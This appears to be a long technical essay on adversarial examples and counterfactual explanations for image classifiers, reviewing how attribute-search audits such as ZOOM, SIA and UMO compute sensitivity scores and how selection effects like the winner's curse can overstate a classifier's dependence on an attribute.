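A single search can also miss other changes that would flip the classifier's answer. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that stops calling a person blond if the hair gets darker or if the person gains a beard. The paper's program searches several times for each photograph and blocks changes it has already used, so a second search could find the beard after the first had found the hair. Blocking helps when either change is enough alone, but undoing changes one at a time is more informative when a flip needs two together.

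### Could an adversary use the error?

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, distinguishes fooling a model from fooling the process in which people use it. In one example, a postal service reads handwritten digits by machine and pays the sender €5 whenever a letter goes to the wrong address. A fraudster can find altered digits that the model misreads, but must print them on an envelope, and poor printing, a different angle or the postal service's camera may undo the effect. A loan applicant has an easier task after discovering that claiming two more pets changes the bank's decision, because the bank probably won't check the claim.

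The average also matters for exploitability. An adversary who gets one try and no feedback succeeds at about the mean flip rate, if they draw edits from the same distribution as the audit. Models A and B from the hair-colour example are equally safe against this adversary, but an adversary who can test all ten colours will succeed on every face with model B.

Many adversaries also need a particular wrong answer. Someone who wants a face-recognition system to accept them as a colleague gains nothing if it mistakes them for a stranger. An attack success rate that counts every changed label therefore overestimates how often these adversaries would succeed.

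### Are counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples the same thing?

Researchers who try to explain automated decisions also search for changes that would alter the answer. A bank might tell an applicant that it refused a loan because their income was £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan at £45,000. This is a *counterfactual explanation*. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that it is formally equivalent to an adversarial example, because both solve

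$$\arg\min_{x'} d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'\neq y.$$

Here $f$ gives a label, $y$ is the original label, $y'$ is the new one, and $d$ measures the distance between the original input and the changed one. If the two are equivalent, it is puzzling that one explains a decision while the other makes the model look incomprehensible.

Browne and Swift conclude that explanations differ from attacks in the meaning of the inputs they change. An applicant understands what income is, but the redness of one pixel means nothing to them. By this reasoning, a semantic attack that changes only hair colour and glasses would produce explanations, as long as the settings control what their names describe. Browne and Swift reject the idea that explanations change a few features while attacks make small changes to many, because researchers have fooled image classifiers by changing a single pixel,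 which nobody would call an explanation. They also reject the idea that adversarial images could not occur in the real world, because some still fool a classifier after someone prints and photographs them.

Freiesleben disagrees that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent, because only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. In a hypothetical case, a digit classifier is always right, but a search can still turn a picture of a 3 into a similar-looking 9, which the classifier correctly labels as a 9. The new picture is a counterfactual but not an adversarial example.

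Freiesleben also argues that a counterfactual has to be the closest input that changes the answer, whereas an adversarial example only has to be close enough for the attacker. Suppose an applicant needs only a higher income to get a loan, but a careless search changes both income and gender. Gender then looks like a cause of the decision even if it had no effect. The same mistake can occur when a semantic attack changes several attributes at once, so it is useful to reset them individually. Which input is closest depends on the distance measure, and Freiesleben acknowledges that choosing the right one is an open problem.

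Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, compared the search methods themselves. For a linear score $f(x)=w^\top x+b$ with its decision boundary at zero, the shortest step to the boundary is

$$\delta=-\frac{f(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

The DeepFool attack takes this step, and so does a standard method for counterfactual explanations if its target score is zero and its distance penalty has the right value. Pawelczyk and colleagues also proved that an attack and an explanation method that both search a generative model's latent code have the same objective if they use the same model and may change every feature.

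The experiments then compared the methods on tables of personal data used to predict income or decide on bail. The rank correlation between the changes two methods made to the features was between 0.90 and 1.00 when both followed gradients or both searched a latent code, and 0.63 for one pair from different families. The experiments did not include images, and they let the explanation methods change every feature. A useful explanation for a loan applicant can't require the applicant to become younger, so the methods may differ more under such limits.

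Pawelczyk and colleagues show that the searches can return the same result, while Freiesleben argues about what we may call that result, so both can be right. If an editor turns down the corners of a smiling mouth and the classifier changes its answer to "not smiling", the edited picture is a counterfactual but reveals no vulnerability. If the editor only adds glasses and the smile remains, the same change of label is an error. Either picture proves local dependence but is not enough to prove reliance.

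A realistic counterfactual can still mislead us about the classifier. Bender and colleagues note that a search may find a local quirk that does not represent how the classifier responds more broadly. To avoid this, they train a smoother substitute to imitate the classifier and use the substitute's gradients to guide the search. Freiesleben warns that a substitute may not be faithful enough to explain the original. Bender and colleagues partly address this by continuing the search until the original classifier's prediction changes. The original's prediction therefore does change, but the substitute influences which of several possible image changes the search finds.

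### Do attacks reveal features that classifiers really use?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that attacks often reveal more than a quirk in how a classifier handles one image, because they change patterns that help it label ordinary photographs correctly, even though people can't see or understand those patterns.

They define a feature as a function $\phi$ that assigns a number to an image. With two classes labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the correct label, and *robustly useful* if it still does after the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each image:

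$$\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

A *non-robust feature* correlates well with the label on average, but an attacker can reverse that correlation with a small change to the image.

To test whether attacks use such features, they carried out the following experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Choose a target label for each training picture.
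3. Change the pixels very slightly so that the classifier gives the target label. To a person, a dog still looks like a dog.
4. Replace the picture's correct label with the target label.
5. Train a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The new classifier was right on 63.3% of the ordinary photographs when targets were chosen at random, and on 43.7% when each original class had a fixed target, such as cat for every dog. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original pictures gave 95.3%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figures were 87.9% for random targets, 64.4% for fixed targets and 96.6% for training on the original pictures.

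A new classifier trained on the slightly changed pictures learned to recognise real cats from pictures that looked like dogs, so the changes must have contained patterns that also occur in photographs of cats. If the changes had exploited only arbitrary faults in the original classifier, the new one should have failed on real photographs. With fixed targets, every picture labelled "cat" looked like a dog, so a classifier that relied on the visible features would have labelled real dogs as cats.

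Some of the success with random targets comes from faint traces of robust features that the attack left in the pictures. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a simple classifier on the altered pictures using only ten features that small changes cannot reverse. It reached 23.5% accuracy with random targets. With fixed targets it reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The 43.7% result with fixed targets is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3% result with random targets.

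### Some flips carry no useful feature

The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues doesn't show that every successful attack uses a predictive feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, designed an attack to avoid such features by pushing one classifier towards the wrong label while keeping ten similar classifiers on the right one. It succeeded 98.6% of the time, almost as often as a standard attack (99.6%). But only 0.8% of its pictures produced the same wrong label in a newly trained classifier, compared with 52.1% for the standard attack.

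Nakkiran then repeated the retraining experiment with fixed targets. A classifier trained on pictures from the standard attack reached 23.7% accuracy on ordinary photographs, while one trained on pictures from the new attack reached 2.5%. Two attacks can therefore have nearly the same success rate even though one changes generally useful patterns and the other exploits flaws specific to one classifier.

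Nakkiran also built a task in which such faults were the only possible explanation. A network had to separate nearly black pictures from nearly white ones, with 10% label noise in the training data. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel. The network fit the noisy labels almost perfectly, but an attack that changed the pixels by 0.01 then changed its answer on nearly every test picture.

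In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They argue that fixing a classifier's faults won't remove the vulnerability that comes from those features. Both sides agree that some adversarial examples come from useful features and others from a classifier's faults.

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to tell whether an attack exploits a fault in one classifier or changes features that other copies of it also use. Crawford and colleagues train four more copies from different random starting points, measure how much the attack changes the copies' average output, and divide this by the typical difference between real photographs of the two classes. A result near 0 suggests a fault in one classifier, and a result near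 1 suggests a change in shared features. On CIFAR-10, many of the weakest successful attacks scored near 0, while stronger attacks mostly changed shared features. The test assumes that the copies learn similar features, and Crawford and colleagues expect many attacks to fall in between.

Pictures from a standard attack kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time under mirror flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes. Pictures from an attack like Nakkiran's kept it 3.9% of the time and returned to the original label 85.7% of the time.

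Another objection is that the patterns may be useful only for one kind of training. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained models on pictures built to contain only non-robust features, both with ordinary labels and with three methods that learn without labels. The worst-performing method reached 31% of the CIFAR-10 accuracy it achieved with the original pictures. The corresponding figure for robust features was 79%. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts, not truly useful features. But a classifier can rely heavily on a shortcut, so this result doesn't undermine the claim that ordinary image classifiers use non-robust features.

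Another of the original findings is harder to defend. Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set from the features of an attack-resistant classifier, and reported that ordinary training on it produced good resistance to attack. Li, Wang and colleagues found only limited resistance when they used a more reliable set of attacks. Crawford and colleagues measured 2.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 61.6% for a classifier trained directly against attacks. The classifier trained on the constructed set had resisted the original attacks but was not robust to others.

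There is also some evidence that non-robust features affect predictions on unedited images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies ordinary test images on which attack-resistant classifiers do better than standard ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the standard classifiers on these images.

### The feature may not be the attribute in the edit's name

Ilyas and colleagues provide good evidence that ordinary classifiers rely on the kinds of patterns that standard attacks change. The evidence comes from their retraining experiment, which combines the changes made to a whole training set, since a single successful attack would not have been enough to show reliance.

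Their attacks, however, made tiny changes to pixels and did not edit named attributes. If a search uses an editor to add glasses and the classifier's output changes to "not smiling", the edit may also have added faint patterns that are common in photographs of unsmiling people. The classifier could be relying on those patterns rather than the glasses. The SemDiff results are a reason to take this possibility seriously, because the "strong jawline" edit succeeded more than twice as often when Dai and colleagues trained it to fool the classifier as when they trained it only to follow the description.

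Retraining would not show which feature was responsible. Suppose researchers label the edited faces "not smiling", train a new classifier on them, and find that it recognises real unsmiling faces. The edits must have contained something useful, but that could be the glasses, a slight change to the mouth or a pattern that nobody can see.

Adding glasses without consulting the classifier would be a more informative test of whether it relies on glasses than searching for a pair that flips the label. If ordinary glasses have no effect and the pair found by the search flips the label, something else in the edit may be responsible, or the search may have found an unusual frame that does affect the classifier. In the second case, the classifier is vulnerable to that frame, but the result still doesn't show that it relies on glasses in general.

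## How do some audits turn an adversarial search into a sensitivity score?

Some published audits search for the edits that most affect a classifier, then report the results as the classifier's sensitivity to each attribute. This *searched score* is an average over many images, like an ordinary audit's score, but it uses edits that an attacker might have chosen for each image.

*Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents an audit of this kind called ZOOM. A user types a list of attributes, such as "bangs" or "lipstick", and ZOOM produces a bar chart of the classifier's sensitivity to each. It needs access to the classifier's gradients but no labelled test photographs.

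### How ZOOM computes its score

ZOOM works on pictures made by StyleGAN, a GAN that builds each picture from a list of numbers called a style vector, $s$. The procedure has four steps:

1. **Turn words into an edit direction.** CLIP represents both texts and pictures as vectors. ZOOM subtracts the vector for "a face" from the vector for "a face with eyeglasses". It then translates the difference into a direction $\Delta s_i$ in the style vector, using a table of how each style number affects CLIP's reading of a picture.
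2. **Edit a generated face.** Each attribute $i$ has a strength $w_i$, which can be positive or negative. The edited picture is
$$\hat x = G\Big(s+\sum_i w_i\,\frac{\Delta s_i}{\lVert\Delta s_i\rVert}\Big).$$
3. **Search for the strengths.** Gradient descent adjusts the strengths to flip the prediction. After each step, ZOOM limits every $w_i$ to a fixed range, because extreme values ruin the picture.
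4. **Record the change in the classifier's output.**

The search minimises a loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\mathcal L_{\text{target}}+\beta\mathcal L_{\text{struct}}+\gamma\mathcal L_{\text{attr}}.$$

$\mathcal L_{\text{target}}$ is the cross-entropy between the new output $f(\hat x)$ and the reverse of the old one, $1-f(x)$. If an age classifier gave the original face a 0.9 probability of being young, the target is 0.1. $\mathcal L_{\text{struct}}$ penalises changes in the picture's overall structure and contrast. $\mathcal L_{\text{attr}}$ penalises edits that change CLIP's prediction of the attribute being classified. Without it, the search could flip an eyeglasses classifier's output by removing the glasses.

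For the bar chart, ZOOM searches along one attribute at a time and averages the size of the change:

$$h_i=\mathbb E_x\,\big|f(x)-f(\hat x_i)\big|.$$

Here $\hat x_i$ is the picture "at the most counterfactual point" that the search found for attribute $i$. The formula is the same as for the mean absolute change in an ordinary audit, except that the search chooses the strength of each edit. Suppose adding bangs changes the score by 0.02 for most edit strengths but by 0.6 in one narrow range. Averaging over evenly spaced strengths would give a value only slightly above 0.02, while a search that found the narrow range would give 0.6.

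The target also affects which faces count most. When the target is $1-f(x)$, the intended change in the prediction is $|1-2f(x)|$, which is 0.8 for a face that starts at 0.9 and zero for one that starts at 0.5. Faces with confident predictions can therefore contribute most to ZOOM's score, whereas a flip rate depends heavily on faces near the threshold.

Finally, ZOOM rescales the scores so that the bars add up to 1. A classifier with scores of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01 gets the same chart as one with 0.8, 0.4 and 0.4. The chart ranks attributes for one classifier, but it can't show which of two classifiers is more sensitive.

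### Did ZOOM find the attribute that mattered?

For an ordinary cat-and-dog classifier, ZOOM gave the highest scores to green eyes and vertical pupils, which are both much more common in cats. For an eyeglasses classifier, it ranked bushy eyebrows highest. There was no known correct ranking for either classifier, so Luo and colleagues also trained classifiers with a dependence they had planted.

One classifier used to test ZOOM predicted age and was trained on 20,200 CelebA photographs: 10,000 of young people with bangs, 10,000 of older people without bangs, and 100 of each of the other two combinations. Bangs alone predicted the label for 99% of these photographs, and bangs had the highest bar in ZOOM's chart. ZOOM also identified the planted attribute in other classifiers, including a moustache classifier trained to depend on pale skin. ZOOM can evidently detect a very strong dependence.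 The test gives less reason to trust the other bars, because nobody knew how high they should have been.

As a further check, the team ran the same kind of search with AttGAN, an editor trained on photographs with attribute labels. Bangs again had the highest score for the age classifier, but the other attributes scored lower than in ZOOM's chart. Luo and colleagues think this is because AttGAN separates attributes better than StyleGAN. If so, some of the sensitivity ZOOM measured for the other attributes came from StyleGAN.

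They also used CLIP to measure which attributes changed during each search. Luo's master's thesis on this work, *Vision Model Diagnosis* (2023), gives the figures for five attributes and two classifiers. The intended attribute always changed more than any other, but in most cases it accounted for less than half of the total change in CLIP's scores. Some of the rest may be noise in the scores. Even so, the figures only weakly support the team's description of the attributes as "highly decoupled".

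The team also asked 34 people whether the edited pictures kept their correct label. Agreement in two groups was 94% and 91% for faces, and 90% and 88% for animals. Some of the changed predictions may therefore have been correct.

### More attributes and more steps

ZOOM can also search over several attributes at once. The table shows the share of pictures whose prediction this search flipped. The first five attributes were bangs, blond hair, bushy eyebrows, pale skin and a pointy nose, and each row adds attributes to those in the row above.

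| Search | Age classifier | Big-lips classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Five attributes | 61.95% | 83.47% |
| Beard added | 72.08% | 90.07% |
| Smiling added | 87.47% | 96.27% |
| Lipstick added | 90.96% | 94.07% |
| Search extended to 200 steps | 92.91% | 94.87% |

The age classifier was the same in every row, so the rise from 61.95% to 92.91% came from a larger search budget, not greater sensitivity. The big-lips classifier flipped slightly less often after lipstick became available, and Joshi and colleagues' random search also did worse after they added a sixth attribute. These drops must come from an imperfect search or a different sample of faces.

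The choice of optimiser also affects how many predictions flip. In a separate comparison, ordinary gradient steps flipped 67.24% of an age classifier's predictions, while steps of a fixed size flipped 50.19%. The fixed-size steps kept the pictures closer to the originals but often oscillated around a poor solution.

### What does training on the flipped pictures show?

Luo and colleagues then used ZOOM to train classifiers. In each round, ZOOM searched for edits that would flip the current classifier's answers, and they trained the classifier to give the edited faces the same answers as the originals. *Flip resistance* is the share of edited pictures on which the classifier keeps its original answer.

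| Classifier | Measure | Ordinary training | Training with ZOOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Accuracy on CelebA | 86.10% | 86.29% |
| Age | Flip resistance, 25 search steps | 19.54% | 97.36% |
| Age | Flip resistance, 100 search steps | 9.04% | 95.65% |
| Big lips | Accuracy on CelebA | 74.36% | 75.39% |
| Big lips | Flip resistance, 25 search steps | 14.12% | 99.19% |
| Big lips | Flip resistance, 100 search steps | 5.93% | 88.91% |

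A classifier can evidently learn to resist ZOOM's edits without losing accuracy. The original age classifier could have relied on bangs and then switched to another feature that predicts age equally well, so maintaining accuracy does not show that it hardly relied on the edited attributes. Jung and colleagues found signs of such a switch in a blond-hair classifier, which became more sensitive to hair length when they penalised it for responding to apparent sex.

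The results also don't show that the retrained classifier stopped relying on bangs. It may have learned to resist only the changes that ZOOM's editor makes. *Unsupervised Model Diagnosis* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested classifiers trained with ZOOM against UMO, a search that isn't limited to a list of attributes. The ZOOM-trained age classifier's flip resistance was 8.59% after 25 steps and zero after 100. An ordinary age classifier scored 0.78% and zero, so training with ZOOM gave almost no protection against the wider search.

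Training with UMO's pictures raised the age classifier's resistance to 98.44% after 25 steps and 96.09% after 100. However, this test used the same kind of search as the training, so the classifier might be as vulnerable to a different search as the ZOOM-trained one was to UMO. The test also appears to have been small, because every resistance figure is a multiple of 1/128.

An ordinary audit before and after training would give more direct evidence about reliance. It would apply the same bangs edits to both classifiers, at strengths chosen in advance, and compare the mean changes. Neither study reports this comparison.

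### Scoring how far the attributes moved

In the same year, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, described another searched score. Their method, SIA, edits real photographs with AttGAN, using 15 attributes on a scale from 0 to 1. At each step $t$, it changes both the attribute settings $a$ and the pixels of the input photograph $x$:

$$a_t=\Pi_a\big(a_{t-1}+\eta\,\text{sign}[\nabla_a L]\big),\qquad x_t=\Pi_x\big(x_{t-1}+\eta\,\text{sign}[\nabla_x L]\big).$$

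$L$ is the classifier's loss on the edited picture $G(x_{t-1},a_{t-1})$, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ keeps the total change within fixed limits. The sign function keeps the gradient's direction but not its size. After the last step $T$, AttGAN produces the final picture $G(x_T,a_T)$ from the altered photograph and settings.

SIA's score for each attribute is the average distance that its setting moved over $N$ photographs:

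$$\text{score}=\frac1N\sum_{p=1}^{N}\big|a_T^{(p)}-a_1^{(p)}\big|.$$

The classifier's output doesn't appear in this formula. If the lipstick setting moves by 0.15, it contributes 0.15 whether the lipstick changed the output by 0.5 or by 0.01.

Because SIA discards the size of the gradient, a weak effect can move a setting as far as a strong one. In the attack experiments, the search took 200 steps of 0.25/255, so no setting could move by more than about 0.2. A setting would move that far if its gradient kept the same sign throughout, however small the gradient was. A setting that starts at 1 can't rise further, so the score also depends on which attributes the photographs already have.

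For a classifier of perceived gender, SIA gave the highest scores to lipstick and beard. The same attributes scored highest when the team searched one attribute at a time. This suggests the ranking didn't depend on searching all the attributes together, but the single-attribute scores also measured distance moved.

The next table separates the parts of the attack. It shows how often each version succeeded against four classifiers.

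| What the attack changes | Eyeglasses | Goatee | Age | Sideburns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reconstruction only) | 0.02% | 3.49% | 0.15% | 3.32% |
| Pixels | 1.83% | 13.58% | 6.10% | 12.51% |
| Attributes | 32.67% | 83.59% | 90.90% | 67.97% |
| Attributes and pixels | 68.20% | 90.51% | 90.38% | 87.08% |

The reconstruction row is a null edit, and its figures are low, so AttGAN's reconstruction errors alone explain few of the flips. Attribute changes accounted for most of the flips for three of the classifiers. For the eyeglasses classifier, adding pixel changes more than doubled the success rate, from 32.67% to 68.20%, so at least 35% of the photographs flipped under the full attack but not under the attribute search alone. Yet SIA's bar chart for the full attack shows only how far the attributes moved.

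Luo and colleagues also measure bias by the standard deviation of the scores across attributes, reasoning that an unbiased model should be equally sensitive to every attribute. The standard deviation fell from 0.1145 for an ordinary eyeglasses classifier to 0.0781 after training on SIA's pictures. A lower value means that the scores are more even, but it doesn't show that the classifier relies less on irrelevant attributes. A classifier that responded strongly and equally to lipstick, beards and hair colour would have a standard deviation of zero, as would one that ignored all three.

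### Searching first and naming the attributes afterwards

ZOOM and SIA need a list of attributes before the search begins. Wang and colleagues object that such a list reflects what the user already suspects. UMO instead learns the edit, then looks for words that describe it.

UMO starts with a random change $\Delta s$ to StyleGAN's style vector and applies the same change to many generated faces. It adjusts $\Delta s$ to flip the classifier's predictions while keeping CLIP's output, the structure of the picture and most of the style vector unchanged. One change may not work on every face, so UMO learns several and, for each face, updates only the most effective one. It repeats the process with a diffusion model so that the results depend less on a single generator.

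To name the edits, UMO computes how CLIP's vector changes between the original and edited pictures, $\Delta h$. For each candidate attribute, it also computes how CLIP's text vector changes when the attribute's name is added to a description, $\Delta t_i$. The attribute's score is the average inner product of the two:

$$S_i=\mathbb E\big[\langle\Delta h,\Delta t_i\rangle\big].$$

GPT-4, a language model, supplied the candidate names. The score measures how well a name matches the visible change, not how much that attribute affected the classifier.

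UMO ranked the planted attribute first in two of three tests, smiling for a gender classifier and lipstick for an eyeglasses classifier. For an age classifier trained to depend on bangs, it ranked brown hair first and bangs second. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the discovery of a real bias, because 85.82% of the brown-haired people in CelebA have the label "young". But about 75% of everyone in CelebA has that label, according to Goldwasser and Hooker, so the link between brown hair and youth is modest. Bangs predicted the label for 99% of the photographs in the planted training set. The classifier may also have used brown hair, but UMO's ranking is poor evidence that it relied on brown hair more than on bangs.

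Another experiment shows why the search has to protect the correct label. When Wang and colleagues removed the CLIP term from the loss, UMO flipped a gender classifier's prediction by changing the person's apparent gender, whereas with the term in place it removed the person's smile.

Goldwasser and Hooker's method has no such protection. It changes the latent code $z$ in whatever direction raises the classifier's output,

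$$z\leftarrow z+\eta\nabla_z f(G(z)),$$

and stops when the output reaches a target. In their CelebA experiments, they raised outputs that started below 0.5 to 0.75 and lowered the others to 0.25. Separate attribute predictors $g_a$ then score the original picture $x$ and the changed picture $x'$. For a yes-or-no attribute, the score is

$$\phi_a=g_a(x')-g_a(x).$$

They averaged these scores over 100 pictures, reversing the sign where the search had lowered the classifier's output. For classifiers of youth, attractiveness and gender, makeup, lipstick and arched eyebrows had some of the largest scores. The scores describe what changes when the search makes a face look younger, more attractive or of a different gender to the classifier. The scores don't show which of the changes caused the new prediction, or whether it was wrong.

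The scores can also miss the main change. In one example, the search changed the classifier's gender prediction and removed the person's hair below the ears from the image. Hair length was not among the attributes, so it had no score. The researchers suggest that wavy hair scored highly for the gender classifier because it was the closest available substitute for hair length.

The four methods all report attribute scores, but they measure different things:

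| Method | What the search changes | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| ZOOM | The strength of one named attribute | Change in the classifier's output |
| SIA | Named attributes and pixels | Distance each attribute setting moved |
| UMO | Any part of the style vector, or a diffusion model's internal features | Match between the visible change and a word |
| Goldwasser and Hooker | Any part of the latent code | Change in a separate attribute predictor |

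Suppose a search adds lipstick and turns the hair blond, but only the lipstick affects the classifier. UMO could give blond hair a high score because the hair visibly changed, and so could Goldwasser and Hooker's method. SIA could too, if a faint gradient had moved the hair setting steadily in one direction. ZOOM tests the two attributes separately, so it should give blond hair a low score unless its hair edit also adds lipstick.

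### Is a search necessary?

Supporters of these methods argue that conventional testing can't cover enough cases. Fifteen binary attributes make 32,768 combinations. A test set with 100 photographs of each combination would need 3.3 million photographs, while CelebA has about 200,000. Collecting and labelling photographs is also expensive and prone to error, and the test set may not resemble the images the classifier will be used on.

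Search is particularly useful for finding rare failures. *SeFaR* (Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test whether vision systems meet written safety requirements. One requirement was that a car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. The program used a diffusion model to change the vehicle ahead, looked for features the failures shared, and concentrated on those features in the next round. It found that changing the vehicle's colour to blue, green or teal consistently led to failures, although teal was not on the original list of colours. An engineer can act on such a failure without knowing how often it will occur.

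The arguments for search are weaker when the aim is to measure reliance. ZOOM needs no labelled test set because it uses a generator and CLIP, not because it searches. An audit can use the same kind of generated pictures and text-driven edits, with strengths chosen in advance, and still avoid a labelled test set.

An auditor can estimate the mean flip rate to within about 3 percentage points by applying a random combination to each of 1,000 independent faces, however many combinations exist. But if only one of the 32,768 combinations causes a flip, this audit has about a 3% chance of including it. Search is therefore much more useful for finding a rare combination than for estimating a mean.

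Luo and colleagues also argue that testing attributes one at a time takes too long, and that SIA saves time by searching all of them together. But they are describing the time needed to run 15 separate searches. A sweep with ten fixed strengths needs only ten edits per face for each attribute and no gradients, whereas a single 100-step search needs about 100 edits and a gradient for each edit.

UMO's case for search is stronger, because an auditor can't sweep an attribute that nobody has thought of. Newer methods also use search to suggest candidates. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) ranks possible edit directions for each classifier by how many verified flips they cause.

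The AI agent that Li and colleagues built, which found CLIP's reliance on classroom backgrounds, also tests its conclusions on new pictures. After proposing an attribute, it generates one set of pictures with the attribute and another without it, then compares the classifier's scores. In one run, the agent first concluded that a classifier favoured teddy bears in educational settings. The new pictures scored highest when a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent revised its explanation.

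## How can a score obtained by search overstate dependence?

A score obtained by search can be high even when the classifier hardly uses the attribute. A search selects the largest change it finds, which is bigger than a typical one and may come from an extreme edit, a side effect of the editor or a free parameter unrelated to the attribute. Some scores also mislead because researchers rescale them or compute them from the optimiser's movements instead of the classifier's output.

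### The largest of many small changes

Suppose earrings have no systematic effect on a smile classifier. Each version of the edit still shifts the score slightly, because the editor also disturbs the lighting or the skin. If these shifts follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the signed average over many edits is close to zero. A search that makes $k$ independent tries and keeps the largest absolute change records something else. The median $m$ of that largest change satisfies

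$$\big(2\Phi(m/\sigma)-1\big)^k=\tfrac12,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the left side is the chance that all $k$ changes are smaller than $m$.

| Tries per face | Median largest change |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0.67\sigma$ |
| 10 | $1.83\sigma$ |
| 100 | $2.70\sigma$ |

If $\sigma$ is 0.03, a hundred tries typically give earrings a score of about 0.08 on each face, compared with 0.02 for one try. Testing more faces doesn't help, because it only narrows the margin of error around the inflated average. The table doesn't apply exactly to gradient search, because its steps aren't independent tries. They move towards larger changes, so they can inflate the score more than the same number of random tries.

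Statisticians call this the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study it in experiments that compare several treatments and adopt the one with the best result. For two treatments with estimated outcomes $\hat\mu_1$ and $\hat\mu_2$ and true means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E[\max(\hat\mu_1,\hat\mu_2)]\ge\max(\mu_1,\mu_2).$$

The winner's estimate is therefore too high on average, even if each estimate is unbiased.

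A result that ranks highest by luck is usually smaller when someone repeats the trial. An image classifier, however, usually gives the same output for the same picture, so a change found by search will recur for that picture. It may not recur when the auditor gives the same person a different pair of earrings, so it is a mistake to treat the largest change as the effect of earrings in general.

A second selection takes place when the auditor reads off the tallest bar in a chart of attributes. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the best of $K$ noisy candidates. Leaving out noise that shifts all candidates together, the winner's expected overstatement is

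$$(1-h^2)\,s\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution, which is about 1.87 for 20 attributes. If the scores differ only by chance, the tallest bar overstates its attribute's score by 1.87 standard deviations. If 90% of the variance is real, the overstatement falls to 0.19 standard deviations. Sampling noise is small in an audit of 10,000 faces, so this second selection matters mainly when the sample is small.

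### One free parameter or 401,408

A search can also have far more freedom than the attribute's name suggests. *SemanticAdv* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) attacked face-verification models, which match two photographs as the same person if their numerical descriptions are close enough. The attack edited one person's photograph until the model matched it to a particular other person. The study used photographs of 1,280 people from CelebA, 17 attributes such as blond hair and eyeglasses, and the image editor StarGAN.

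StarGAN's encoder turns a photograph and an attribute setting into a *feature map*, a large block of numbers from which its decoder draws the new picture. The team compared two ways of searching between the original setting $c$ and the edited setting $c_{\text{new}}$. One mixes the settings themselves, with a single number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$c^*=\alpha c+(1-\alpha)c_{\text{new}}.$$

The other mixes the two feature maps, $F$ for the original setting and $F_{\text{new}}$ for the edited one:

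$$F^*=\beta\odot F+(1-\beta)\odot F_{\text{new}}.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so $\beta$ contains a separate number between 0 and 1 for every entry. The map Qiu and colleagues chose has $512\times28\times28=401{,}408$ entries.

Searching over $\alpha$ succeeded in 0.08% of cases against one ResNet-101 model, while searching over $\beta$ succeeded in 100%. Both rates are for a threshold at which the model wrongly accepts one in 1,000 pairs of different people. At a stricter threshold of one in 10,000, the rates were 0% and 99.45%. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the feature map gives the attack more freedom to manipulate the picture.

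A simple calculation shows how much that freedom could matter. Let $t_j$ be the progress towards the target person from replacing entry $j$ of the original map with the edited entry. Suppose that these contributions add up, are independent, and have mean zero and standard deviation $\tau$, so the attribute has no systematic effect. Replacing all $N$ entries gives a total with standard deviation

$$\tau\sqrt N\approx 634\,\tau.$$

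A search over $\beta$ can replace only the entries that help, which gives an expected total of

$$N\,\mathbb E[\max(0,t_j)]=\frac{N\tau}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx160{,}000\,\tau,$$

about 250 times as much. The real factor is probably much smaller, because neighbouring entries are related and Qiu and colleagues penalised abrupt differences within $\beta$. But even an attribute with no effect of its own can supply plenty of small changes for a search to combine.

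The study's supplement supports this explanation. Qiu and colleagues also tested ordinary full-strength edits, counting a success if any of the 17 attributes worked. Across four models, these edits succeeded for at most four of 1,280 people (0.31%) at the looser threshold and for nobody at the stricter ones. They conclude that the attack succeeds because of the adversarial perturbation that the mixing adds. A standard pixel attack, which used no attributes, also succeeded every time. A 100% success rate for an attack guided by blond hair is therefore almost no evidence that the model relies on hair colour.

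Searching a generative model's latent code may also produce changes that people can't readily see or name. *Latent Magic* (2023) reports that attacks on the latent code of an image autoencoder fooled classifiers about as often as pixel attacks did, and that the changes were harder to see.

### What do "best", "average" and "worst" mean here?

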